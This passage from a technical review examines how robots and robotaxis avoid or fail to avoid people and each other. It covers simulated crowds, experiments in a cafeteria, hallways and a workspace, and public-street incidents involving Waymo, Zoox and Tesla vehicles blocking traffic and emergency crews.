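Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, trained a policy for a commercial service robot that can neither reverse nor sidestep. Their simulated pedestrians follow a simplified social force model with a fixed reaction rule. They react to the robot only when it is within 2 metres and inside a 200-degree arc in front of them, and they steer around it but do not slow down for it. They also stop at random now and then.

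The policy receives an estimate of the *time to collision* with each person, the gap between them divided by the speed at which it is closing. Collisions and timeouts each carry a 50-point penalty. Malmir and colleagues tested the policy in a walled room 10 metres square, with 10,000 runs for each crowd size.

| Pedestrians | Success | Hit a pedestrian | Hit a wall | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
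| 5 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

The robot almost never froze, but about one in six runs with ten pedestrians ended in a collision with a pedestrian. In 78 per cent of those collisions, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot, in 38 per cent the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second, and in 94 per cent the robot was within the pedestrian's field of view.

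Malmir and colleagues then added a rule that stopped the robot's forward motion whenever the time to collision fell below a threshold. With ten pedestrians, a threshold of half a second lowered the collision rate only slightly, to 16.4 per cent. A threshold of two seconds raised it to 30.9 per cent and timeouts to 14.0 per cent, because the simulated pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. Real pedestrians would probably walk round it. Malmir and colleagues consider a temporary stop the safer failure among real people, but a robot trained with their simulator and reward learns the opposite.

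They list published results for earlier policies as baselines but warn against ranking them, since those tests used invisible robots and different rooms. Comparing their own policy with a version retrained without the time to collision is more informative. Over four training runs of each version, average success with ten pedestrians was 78.6 per cent with the time to collision and 72.0 per cent without it.

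The physical test used the real robot at half speed with five virtual pedestrians. The robot had no software for detecting people, so the test checked its controls but not its ability to avoid real pedestrians.

### When both sides adjust

AVOCADO changes how much of the avoiding the robot does itself. ORCA splits the required change in velocity, *u*, equally between the robot and its neighbour. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues instead assume that the neighbour will make a share *α* of the change and have the robot make the remaining 1 − *α*.

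The robot updates its estimate with an equation from *opinion dynamics*, the mathematics of how people in a group change each other's views. The estimate is stored as *o* = 2*α* − 1, which runs from −1 for a neighbour who does nothing to 1 for one who does everything, and it changes according to

d*o*/d*t* = −*ko* + *kA* tanh(*ao* + *ce*) + *b*

The attention *A* is close to 0 while a collision is far off and rises towards 1 as the collision approaches. The evidence *e* is positive if the neighbour's last change of velocity supplied more than half of *u*, and negative if it supplied less. The constants *a* and *c* weight the old opinion and the new evidence, *k* sets the speed, and *b* is a bias. While *A* is small, the estimate stays near its starting value, *b*/*k*. Once *A* passes a threshold, that value becomes unstable and the estimate moves towards either "cooperative" or "not cooperative".

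As printed, the formula for *e* uses the size of the neighbour's change along *u* but not its sign, so a neighbour who swerves the wrong way also counts as cooperative. The method also doesn't distinguish a neighbour who was unwilling to give way from one who was blocked by a third person. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

In simulated head-on meetings, an AVOCADO robot that started out optimistic about its neighbour's cooperation hit a neighbour that did nothing to avoid it. A robot that started out pessimistic avoided that neighbour, but two pessimistic AVOCADO robots hit each other. A robot that started with a balanced estimate avoided both kinds of neighbour.

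Two robots that estimate each other's share of the avoidance can mislead each other. Suppose each robot sees what share the other just took and takes the rest. Both start by assuming the other will do nothing, so each makes the whole course change. Each then sees the other doing everything and does nothing, which puts them back on a collision course, so next time both do everything again. The same rule finds the right share in one step when the neighbour's share is fixed.

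Slower updates fix this. If each robot moves only a quarter of the way to the share it calculates it needs, both go from 1 to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56, and approach one half. But if the neighbour does nothing, a robot that starts at one half reaches only 0.63, 0.72 and 0.79 in its first three updates, when it should be at 1. An update fast enough for a neighbour that does nothing can therefore be too fast when two copies of the same robot meet.

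The stability results for AVOCADO concern one robot's estimate and treat the evidence as given, so they don't settle what happens when two robots' estimates influence each other. The simulations are encouraging, since AVOCADO had the highest success rates in crowds of 10 to 25 agents with varying shares of cooperative robots. When all the agents in a circle ran ORCA, they deadlocked. SARL robots surrounded by other SARL robots moved erratically and sometimes collided, probably because of a reciprocal dance. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also ran 33 trials with physical robots and 19 people, without telling the people how to behave. In one trial, the pedestrians made no effort to avoid the robots, and the robots did all the avoiding.

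*Variable-responsibility ORCA*, which Guo and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts each agent's share of responsibility through communication. As Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe it, the method drops ORCA's equal split and solves an additional optimisation problem so that agents reach their goals sooner. Agents that exchange messages can agree on shares that add up to one instead of guessing. But the method requires every agent to communicate with its neighbours, so it cannot be used with pedestrians.

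### Why recorded crowds mislead as well

Some researchers use recordings of real pedestrians instead of made-up rules. *A comparative evaluation of machine learning methods for robot navigation* (2020) moved a virtual robot through the recorded paths of people in New York's Grand Central Station and counted its collisions with them. A reinforcement-learning policy was among the fastest planners tested and significantly reduced collisions.

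The paths in such a test are real, but the people cannot react to the robot. If a woman in the recording walks into the virtual robot, the test counts a collision even if she would have stepped aside for a real one. The recording also leaves out problems a real robot would cause, such as people stopping to look at it or hesitating and blocking someone behind them. Trautman's test on recorded crowds had the same weakness.

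Recordings are better suited to testing forecasts, because a forecast alone doesn't change where anyone walks. *Learning When to Adapt* tested its estimator this way, on recordings of people near a real moving robot. But better forecasts don't necessarily improve navigation. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) found that a physical robot was no safer or more efficient with a more accurate predictor than when it assumed that people would keep their velocity.

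### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show which of two planners does better among people who follow a stated rule, if both planners face the same crowd, room and time limit. In the retraining test by Malmir and colleagues, for example, each of the four policies that had the time to collision succeeded more often than each of the four without it, for every crowd size.

Success rates from different papers are much harder to compare. SARL succeeded in 100 per cent of runs in its original test, which had five pedestrians who could not see the robot. Van Der Meer and colleagues found a rate close to that with 25 pedestrians who could see it, while Shen and colleagues measured 45 per cent with 30 who never responded. Kabir and Mysorewala list the lack of uniform evaluation among the field's main problems.

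More varied simulators should make policies less dependent on one setting. Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, warn that training and testing in simplistic environments limits how well policies cope with new ones. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) offers more diverse scenes and more lifelike body movements. But a simulated pedestrian can walk realistically and still react to a robot in a way no person would.

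Simulations alone cannot show that people fit the model, however many are run. Shen and colleagues tested average response probabilities from 0 to 70 per cent, and only observations of people can show which of these is realistic, if any. The recordings used in *Learning When to Adapt* contain 226 labelled pedestrians near a moving robot. Of these, 59 avoided it, 149 were neutral and 18 were drawn towards it. Even these labels do not settle whether people fit the model, because a neutral pedestrian might have stepped aside if the robot had come closer. The ORCA and social-force crowds described here also leave out people who walk up to a robot out of curiosity.

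## Experiments with robots among real people

Trautman and colleagues tested a robot in Caltech's student cafeteria to find out whether real people make room for one. Over about three months, they attempted around 800 runs through the lunchtime crowd and completed 488.

### A robot at lunchtime

The robot had to travel 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain while five to thirty people fetched their lunch. Nobody told the diners how to behave, but signs at the doors warned them about the robot and the filming. The first version carried a laptop and a camera about 90 centimetres above the floor, and diners hardly noticed it when there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers therefore built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

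The researchers compared five ways of controlling the robot. The *independent planner* forecast each person's path separately, allowing for several possible destinations, but did not model people's reactions to the robot. Two planners used interacting Gaussian processes (IGP), the joint forecast in which the robot and the people make room for each other. The basic version assumed one destination per person, while the multi-goal version allowed for several. A *reactive planner* drove straight towards the goal and chose only its speed, looking half a second ahead. Finally, six people drove the robot by remote control. The independent and multi-goal planners used the same forecasts of where individuals might go, so the difference between their results is the best measure of what modelling cooperation adds.

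The researchers also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles (RVO) but abandoned them. The tracking data were noisy, and the robot behaved erratically, even failing to respond to a single person walking straight at it. Making the collision cone less aggressive did not help enough. Trautman and colleagues also objected that RVO relies on everyone choosing velocities by a fixed rule, which people don't do.

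### Emergency stops

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot to keep it from hitting people. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, the operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe, whether or not they would have collided. In a dense crowd somebody is nearly always within a metre, so the count depended heavily on the operator's judgement. The paper doesn't report whether operators knew which planner was running.

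By this measure, the independent planner was unsafe in 63 per cent of its 126 runs, basic IGP in 28 per cent of 89, and multi-goal IGP in 19 per cent of 108.

The reactive planner and the human drivers had no unsafe runs, by design. The reactive planner slowed down sharply as the crowd grew denser, and above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for people to leave. It could not steer round anyone, so an equally cautious but more agile planner might have got further. The multi-goal planner was nearly as fast as the human drivers at most densities. The drivers found it challenging to get through crowds denser than 0.4 people per square metre and extremely difficult above 0.8.

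Trautman and colleagues see the independent planner's failures as a form of freezing. The planner worked as if nobody could see the robot, so it found no way through the crowd and sent the robot creeping along the walls. The robot couldn't move precisely enough for this, and many runs failed. Part of the 63 per cent therefore comes from imprecise driving near walls, but the robot was there only because the planner did not account for cooperation.

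### Correcting for crowd density

The study's headline ratio of about 3.3 is 63 divided by 19, but the independent planner made more of its runs in dense crowds. The table shows the number of unsafe runs and the total number of runs in each of seven density bands, from lowest to highest.

| Density band | Independent | Basic IGP | Multi-goal IGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
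| 2 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 3 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| 4 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 5 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 6 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 7 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

The remaining runs (11, 32 and 16) were all safe. Judging by the percentages Trautman and colleagues quote, the second band is at about 0.3 people per square metre, the fourth at about 0.6 and the fifth near 0.8. The four densest bands contain 46 per cent of the independent planner's runs but only 19 per cent of the multi-goal planner's.

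The paper does not correct for this, but its counts allow a rough recalculation. If the multi-goal planner had met the same mix of crowds as the independent planner and kept its own unsafe rate in each band, about 32 per cent of its runs would have been unsafe, and the ratio would fall from 3.3 to about 2. For basic IGP, the same calculation gives 42 per cent and a ratio of 1.5. Applying the independent planner's rates to the multi-goal planner's crowds gives a ratio of about 2.4.

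The correction may go too far, because density is averaged over the whole run and an emergency stop in a dense crowd ends the run before the robot reaches emptier floor. A planner that needs many stops may therefore appear to have faced denser crowds. The reactive planner waited so long that the crowd thinned, which lowered its average. There were also very few runs in the densest bands. All five multi-goal runs in the top two bands were unsafe, so there is no sign that modelling cooperation helps once people stand almost shoulder to shoulder.

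The results are also uncertain because the researchers attempted about 300 runs that they did not complete. The paper doesn't report why these runs failed or which planners they used.

Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the nearby operator probably influenced the crowd. The signs may have influenced it too. Both were present for every planner, but they may not have helped every planner equally. If the operator's presence makes people more willing to step aside, a planner that relies on this benefits most.

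Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that a robot in a moderately dense crowd does better if it expects people to make room. The robot's movements also had a side effect that no forecast covered. When a collision seemed imminent, the robot stopped driving forward but kept turning on the spot to look for a new path. One diner worked this out and kept moving around to stay in front of it.

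### What crowds lose when a few people stop paying attention

People walking in opposite directions through the same space tend to form *lanes* without planning to, with everyone following someone going the same way. *Robust spatial self-organization in crowds of asynchronous pedestrians* notes that lanes make traffic flow more efficiently.

Murakami, Feliciani and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual anticipation can contribute to self-organization in human crowds*, tested whether lanes depend on people anticipating one another. They had groups of students walk past each other while a few looked at their phones. According to a news report, *If you look at your phone while walking* (2021), distracted students at the front of a group slowed the whole group and delayed lane formation. Those at the back had no such effect, probably because they could follow the person ahead.

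The distracted students took large steps sideways and dodged others abruptly. The students without phones also moved less smoothly than they did when nobody was distracted. People in a crowd thus avoid collisions jointly, and a person who stops contributing makes it harder for the others. This supports joint prediction's assumption that people's paths depend on each other. It also suggests that a robot that does not respond to people could disturb more people than the few it meets directly, although the experiment included no robot.

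Pedestrians form lanes only if they are heading in similar or opposite directions. In *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds*, volunteers crossed an 8-by-6-metre area of a gymnasium, entering and leaving by assigned gates. The lanes broke down when the researchers increased the spread of directions to about 16 degrees. People also walked faster when the crowd was orderly. A robot in a cafeteria, where diners head for different counters, probably can't rely on finding a lane to join.

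### Choosing a side in a hallway

Mavrogiannis, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) compared robot navigation strategies by how people moved around the robot in a crowded environment (*Effects of Distinct Robot Navigation Strategies on Human Behavior*). Goyal and colleagues applied this approach to head-on meetings in their hallway experiments.

In the first experiment, 45 people played factory inspectors. They walked up and down a hallway 2 metres wide to put stickers on a board at each end, and a slow robot came towards them every time. The robot used five strategies with each person. In the first, it made its destination obvious. In the second, it signalled a passing side that the researchers had picked at random. In the third, it estimated which side the person was likely to take and signalled the other one. In the fourth, called Social Momentum, it reinforced whichever passing side was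 already emerging from its own and the person's movements. In the fifth, it avoided collisions without signalling anything.

To signal an intention, the robot needs a model of how an observer will interpret its movements. For the first three strategies, the model gives each possible intention *g* the probability

*P*(*g*) = exp(−*C*(*g*)/*λ*) / Σ exp(−*C*(*g*′)/*λ*)

where *C*(*g*) is the cost of the robot's path if *g* is what it intends, and the sum covers all possible intentions. The parameter *λ* represents inattention. If passing on the right costs 1 unit less than passing on the left, an observer with *λ* = 0.5 is 88 per cent sure that the robot will pass on the right. With *λ* = 2 the figure is only 62 per cent, so the robot has to exaggerate its movement more to be equally clear. The robot chooses its path partly to raise the probability of its true intention early on.

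Participants rated the robot's competence on a nine-point scale. The two strategies that adapted to the person scored 5.8 (Social Momentum) and 5.7. The random-side strategy and the strategy without signals both scored 5.1, and signalling the destination scored 4.6. Participants sped up and slowed down less with all three passing-side strategies than with the other two. One participant complained that the robot signalling its destination "took the same path I was moving".

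These results favour a robot that reacts to people, but the reason is less clear. The adaptive strategies signalled a side and also chose one that suited the person. The choice of side may matter more than the signal, because participants gave similar answers for all five strategies when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot would go. However, people moved more smoothly even when the robot signalled a random side, so committing to a side seems to help in itself.

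In a second experiment, also with 45 people, the researchers distracted the participants. Signalling still led to smoother walking, but people's ratings did not consistently reflect the benefit.

These robots used constant-velocity forecasts rather than the more elaborate joint forecasts that Trautman recommends for crowds. The experiments support responding to people's choices, but they show that a robot can do so in a simple encounter without joint forecasts.

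### Better forecasts in a tight space

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested whether better forecasts of human motion lead to better robot navigation. Pairs of people built towers from coloured blocks in a space 3.5 metres square, walking between small tables while a robot also moved between them. The experiment took place in Michigan, with a slim robot that weighed 25 kilograms, and in Toulouse, with one about twice as wide that weighed 227 kilograms. The analysis covers 80 people, half from each site.

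Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot. One ignored people, and the other four used the same planner but predicted people's movements differently. The first of these four assumed that people would stand still, and the second that they would keep their velocity. The third used the *Human Scene Transformer*, a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians. The fourth used *CoHAN*, which plans the robot's and the people's paths together and assumes that they share the work of avoiding each other.

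The researchers measured the model's forecasting error as the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions over the next 4.8 seconds.

| Forecast | Average error, Michigan | Average error, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| People keep their velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

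Assuming constant velocity gave the lowest forecast error at both sites. But robots and people together reached fewer goals per second when the forecasts were more accurate. People walked more smoothly, although they did not report less discomfort or a lower workload. These results agree with the earlier, smaller experiment by Poddar and colleagues.

One reason is that average error doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Suppose someone walking at 1 metre per second is 3 metres from the point where her path crosses the robot's. One model predicts a speed of 0.75 metres per second and another predicts 1.25. Both have an average error of 0.65 metres over the 4.8 seconds, but the first predicts that she will reach the crossing after 4 seconds, and the second after 2.4. If the robot needs 3.5 seconds to clear the crossing, it will wait if it uses the second forecast, but if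 it uses the first, it will go ahead and block her way when she arrives after 3 seconds.

The cooperative models did not do clearly better than the simple ones, and the robot that ignored people had higher team productivity than either cooperative model. People took less direct paths around the CoHAN robot than around any other, and they felt less comfortable with it than with the robots that expected them to stand still or keep their velocity. The Human Scene Transformer did better on comfort than the robot that ignored people, but no better than the two simple forecasts.

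Stratton and colleagues then measured how much the robot and the people each did to avoid collisions. The measure is positive when an agent moves to prevent a future collision, zero when it does nothing, and negative when it moves towards a more direct collision. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan the robot scored 0.032 and the people −0.041, so on average people there made collisions with the robot slightly more likely. They often ignored the small robot and reached around it to place a block.

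People may have respected the heavier robot more, but the two groups also differed in age and country, so Stratton and colleagues cannot separate these effects. CoHAN's forecasts were much worse in Michigan, as expected, because the model relies on equal cooperation and people there offered none.

This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that people do their share to avoid collisions, but it does not show that a robot should ignore how people react. A robot that ignores people can be productive only if they keep out of its way, and this one's top speed of 0.3 metres per second gave them plenty of time to do so. People at both sites also walked faster when the robot took longer routes, so greater efficiency for one side partly meant less for the other. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to CoHAN, which needed so much computation that it could update its plan only 8 times a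 second, compared with 50 times for the simple forecasts.

Robots may need to assume different levels of cooperation in the cafeteria and the workspace. A diner on the way to the buffet can easily step aside, while someone carrying a block to the table has more reason to push past a robot in her way. A planner that estimates cooperation from each person's behaviour would suit both settings better than one that assumes a fixed amount.

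### Comfort beside a robot

In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 people walk towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. In some trials the robot steered itself using the social force model, in which people and walls push it away. In others it used a modified version, in which the push depended on the time to collision. In the remaining trials, a trained operator at the end of the hallway steered the robot at a fixed speed of 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second. The researchers told participants that the robot was driving itself in every trial.

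Each participant encountered both autonomous versions of the robot and one of the two remotely driven versions, in a block of five trials for each. The order of the blocks varied between participants. They rated every trial from 1 to 5.

| Control | Closest distance | Shortest time to collision | Comfort (median) | Smoothness (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 0.73 m | 0.58 s | 3 | 4 |
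| Social force with time to collision | 0.99 m | 1.01 s | 4 | 4 |
| Operator, 1.4 m/s | 0.95 m | 0.71 s | 4 | 5 |
| Operator, 2.8 m/s | 1.02 m | 0.53 s | 4 | 5 |

Of the two autonomous versions, people clearly preferred the one that used time to collision, which kept further away and drove more slowly. But they felt slightly more comfortable with the robot when an operator drove it at 1.4 metres per second, even though it came at least as close and left them less time. Half of the ratings for the operator's robot lay between 4 and 5, compared with 3 to 4 for the better autonomous version. Even at 2.8 metres per second, about the speed of a jogger, the operator's robot tended to get higher comfort ratings than the basic social force robot, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

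Jafari and colleagues suspect that smoothness explains the difference, since people rated both remotely driven robots as smoother. They don't know which features made the movement feel smooth. An experienced driver may have anticipated what the walker would do, whereas neither autonomous version forecast people's movements. The driver may also have made fewer corrections. Because the experiment doesn't separate these explanations, it gives only indirect support for modelling how people react.

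It does show that a robot can get past one cooperative person without such a model, since the two autonomous versions completed all their passes without a collision. The participants were volunteers who already trusted robots more than most people do, and the hallway had room for both the person and the robot. The researchers also drove the robot through groups of people on a real pavement, but only as a demonstration.

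In an emergency, people may prefer a robot that avoids the encounter altogether. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) compared four strategies for robots during an evacuation, with 28 participants. On most measures, people preferred the strategy in which the robots hid out of the way. The effect of the choice of strategy on how calm and how efficient the evacuation felt depended on whether the surroundings had niches.

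### Eight controllers on one robot

In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested eight controllers on the same wheeled robot to make results easier to compare. They ran each controller five times in each of eight situations. The 320 runs involved 30 participants and took place in an area of 4 by 5 metres.

Six of the controllers were versions of two standard planners. The *dynamic window approach* scores the velocities the robot can reach in the next moment. *Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) samples many possible paths and plans further ahead. Each planner came in a basic version that treated people as obstacles, a version that also penalized driving close to people, especially in front of them, and a version with a penalty calculated from the social force model. The last two controllers were ORCA and the social force model on its own.

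The robot reached its goal in 278 runs. Of the 42 failures, 24 were timeouts, 8 were collisions with walls or objects, 7 were collisions with people, and 3 were software failures.

The dynamic window approach with the extra penalty around people was the only controller to succeed in all 40 of its runs. It has no model of cooperation, so a robot could be reliable in this small space without one. But in seven of the eight situations, the participants had instructions to treat the robot as another person and change course to avoid a collision, which meant they cooperated whether or not the planner accounted for it.

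ORCA performed worse. In the simplest situation, with one person walking towards the robot along a corridor and keeping right, it succeeded in three of five runs, while all six versions of the standard planners succeeded every time. In a narrow turn with someone coming the other way, it succeeded once. It also made the robot zigzag. In one situation where two people crossed the robot's path from opposite sides, the robot's changes of heading added up to an average of 41 radians, or about six and a half full turns, compared with 1.7 radians under the basic dynamic window approach.

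ORCA's proof assumes that everyone runs ORCA, so these failures don't contradict it. They do show how little the proof guarantees among people, and they are consistent with what happened with RVO in the cafeteria. The robot also could not move sideways, which may explain part of the zigzagging. ORCA did keep the robot out of people's immediate space better than most controllers did.

More cautious robots did not always do better. In the narrow turn, the basic dynamic window approach succeeded in all five runs, but the version with the social force cost succeeded only once. The robot blocked the passage by stopping halfway round the corner just as the pedestrian appeared. MPPI with the same cost succeeded every time. Participants also tended to rate this combination highest, and Trepella and colleagues consider it the best overall compromise.

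In the last situation, a participant deliberately blocked the robot's path from about 50 centimetres away. Six of the eight controllers still reached the goal every time, though some took long detours. ORCA's paths averaged 10.9 metres, compared with 5.0 metres for the most reliable controller.

Each combination had only five runs, so most of these differences are tendencies. After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences in heading changes were significant in seven of the eight situations. The only significant difference in the participants' ratings was for naturalness in the narrow turn.

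Trepella and colleagues had also wanted to include policies trained by reinforcement learning, but these were not yet usable in a laboratory despite high success rates in simulated crowds. Most of those trained with social costs failed to generalise to the real robot. A popular attention-based policy could choose only one action every two seconds on the robot's computer, which was too slow to be safe.

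### When a machine does the avoiding for people

A robot's behaviour can also affect how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023), 300 people drove robotic vehicles over the internet, in pairs, in a game that required them to coordinate. With automatic braking, people gave way to each other more often. Communication helped them make concessions to each other. With automatic steering, this reciprocity never developed, and people pursued their own interest.

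A plausible reason is that a driver whose car swerves by itself no longer has to give way to avoid a crash, and so has no favour to return. Shirado, Christakis and Kasahara (2025) followed this up in *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, with 120 pairs of people who drove either physical or virtual cars. Realism encouraged reciprocity, but steering assistance again made people more self-interested.

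Both assistance systems prevent collisions, but they had opposite effects on people's willingness to give way. This is a problem for any planner that learns from recordings how cooperative people are. If the people in the recordings steered for themselves but those on the road have a machine that steers for them, the planner may expect drivers to give way when they no longer do.

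## Robotaxis and delivery robots on public streets

Most explanations of why robotaxis (driverless taxis) block a street are inferences, because the evidence is usually a bystander's video and a statement from the company. A video shows where the cars stood and whether they moved, but not what their software predicted or whether a remote employee was already giving instructions. In the experiments with people, by contrast, researchers knew which planner the robot was running and could repeat an encounter.

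### Three Waymos on a dead-end street

On 6 December 2025, three empty cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, blocked a residential street in San Francisco. In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo says two of them made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street. A third Waymo, coming downhill, could not get past, and residents could not drive out. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) mentions a second clip showing a Waymo employee at the scene.

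The neighbours filmed only the aftermath, so their videos don't show which car moved into the other, or whether each had expected the other to wait. Two of the cars may have stopped because they had touched, as human drivers are also supposed to do, and the third because it had no room to pass. This explanation fits the facts as well as the one suggested by the word "standoff", that every car was waiting for another to go first.

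The case shows that cars from one company, presumably running the same software, can get in each other's way. ORCA's guarantee for robots that share a rule does not cover a car halfway through a three-point turn, because the car can only move forwards or back along an arc and has very little room either way.

### When the traffic lights went out

Two weeks later, on 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles cross in order of arrival, but they sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

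Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 40 employees each answer one request a minute. Cars hardly wait if 30 requests arrive each minute, but if 50 arrive, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block others, which may then need help too. The real numbers are unknown because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.

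The consequences are better documented because the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

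SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is more than Waymo had in the city. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so some cars must have stalled more than once.

The reason the backlog got so bad is less certain. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offers several other possibilities, which he labels as speculation. The power cut may have disrupted the cars' wireless connection, or the cars may have rejected everything the remote staff suggested. A poor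 system for sorting and assigning requests could also have made the delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would have. Waymo's account fits this last explanation best, though it doesn't rule out the others.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

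Smith also wants the industry's standard for levels of automation to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. The standard requires a level 4 system to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" without human help when it can't continue. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, may belong in level 3. Passive safety has the same gap, because a car at rest meets the requirement even if an ambulance is stuck behind it.

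A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably not have revealed the problem. Stopping to ask staff is a cautious rule for a single car, and Waymo writes that it worked in smaller outages. It failed when many cars followed it at once and depended on the same staff, because cars could then delay each other without meeting on the road. Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

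### Three companies' cars on one narrow street

In October 2026, a video from Austin, Texas, showed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox blocking each other. The evidence for what happened is thin. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) is a short blog post that embeds the video. The fullest description, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (凤凰网, 2026), is a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news site Phoenix.

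According to this article, the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on in a street with parked cars on both sides, and the Cybercab also got involved. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way, and that repeated attempts did not resolve the deadlock. Neither account includes how long the cars were stuck or how they got free.

The article blames the lack of a common way to settle who goes first. Each company's cars decide for themselves and cannot communicate with another company's, whereas human drivers would use eye contact or a wave. This explanation is plausible, but the article infers it from the video. The headline says no car would give way to another, yet the article describes the Cybercab trying to do so. The Cybercab may have had too little room behind it, or the Waymo may not have recognised the reversing as an offer to give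 way. Remote employees may also have been involved. Without the companies' logs, outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

Herger suggests another cause, which is that the companies trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. If so, data recorded before the other fleets arrived do not represent current traffic well.

A second Austin jam, in early November, is a little better documented. Chase Dowling was riding in a Cybercab when, by his account, a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with it, just as another Waymo came up behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces his photographs, which show the Cybercab boxed in, but the only evidence for the wrong turn is Dowling's account. If he is right, the jam began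 with an ordinary driving error, not a dispute over priority. The Cybercab had nowhere to go, so one of the two Waymos had to move first.

Such meetings will probably become more common as fleets grow. If the cars are spread over the city the same way as before, doubling both fleets quadruples the number of meetings between them. Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi service had more than 1,000 registered vehicles in Texas by late October 2026.

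### Emergency crews and police officers

Regulators worried more about robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles than about standoffs between robotaxis. On 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin's nightlife district, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger blocked an ambulance. Waymo and emergency officials confirmed this to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). In a bystander's video, the car inches forward but does not clear the road. A police officer appears to speak to the company through the car's loudspeaker, then gets in and drives it away.

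Waymo says the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Both accounts can be true, because a car halfway through a U-turn takes up more of the street than one parked along it. The ambulance took another route, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the encounter did not significantly hinder the response.

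Other cases affected the crews more directly. Austin fire officials told The Austin Chronicle that a Waymo entered a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck once the hose filled with pressurised water. Local media reported that in late May 2026 a Waymo in Dallas partially blocked fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, sent developers of driverless vehicles a warning letter, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates to 8 July 2026. In it, NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of these vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares or traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference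 With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) notes that the agency named neither companies nor specific incidents. Outsiders therefore can't check how many cases make up the pattern.

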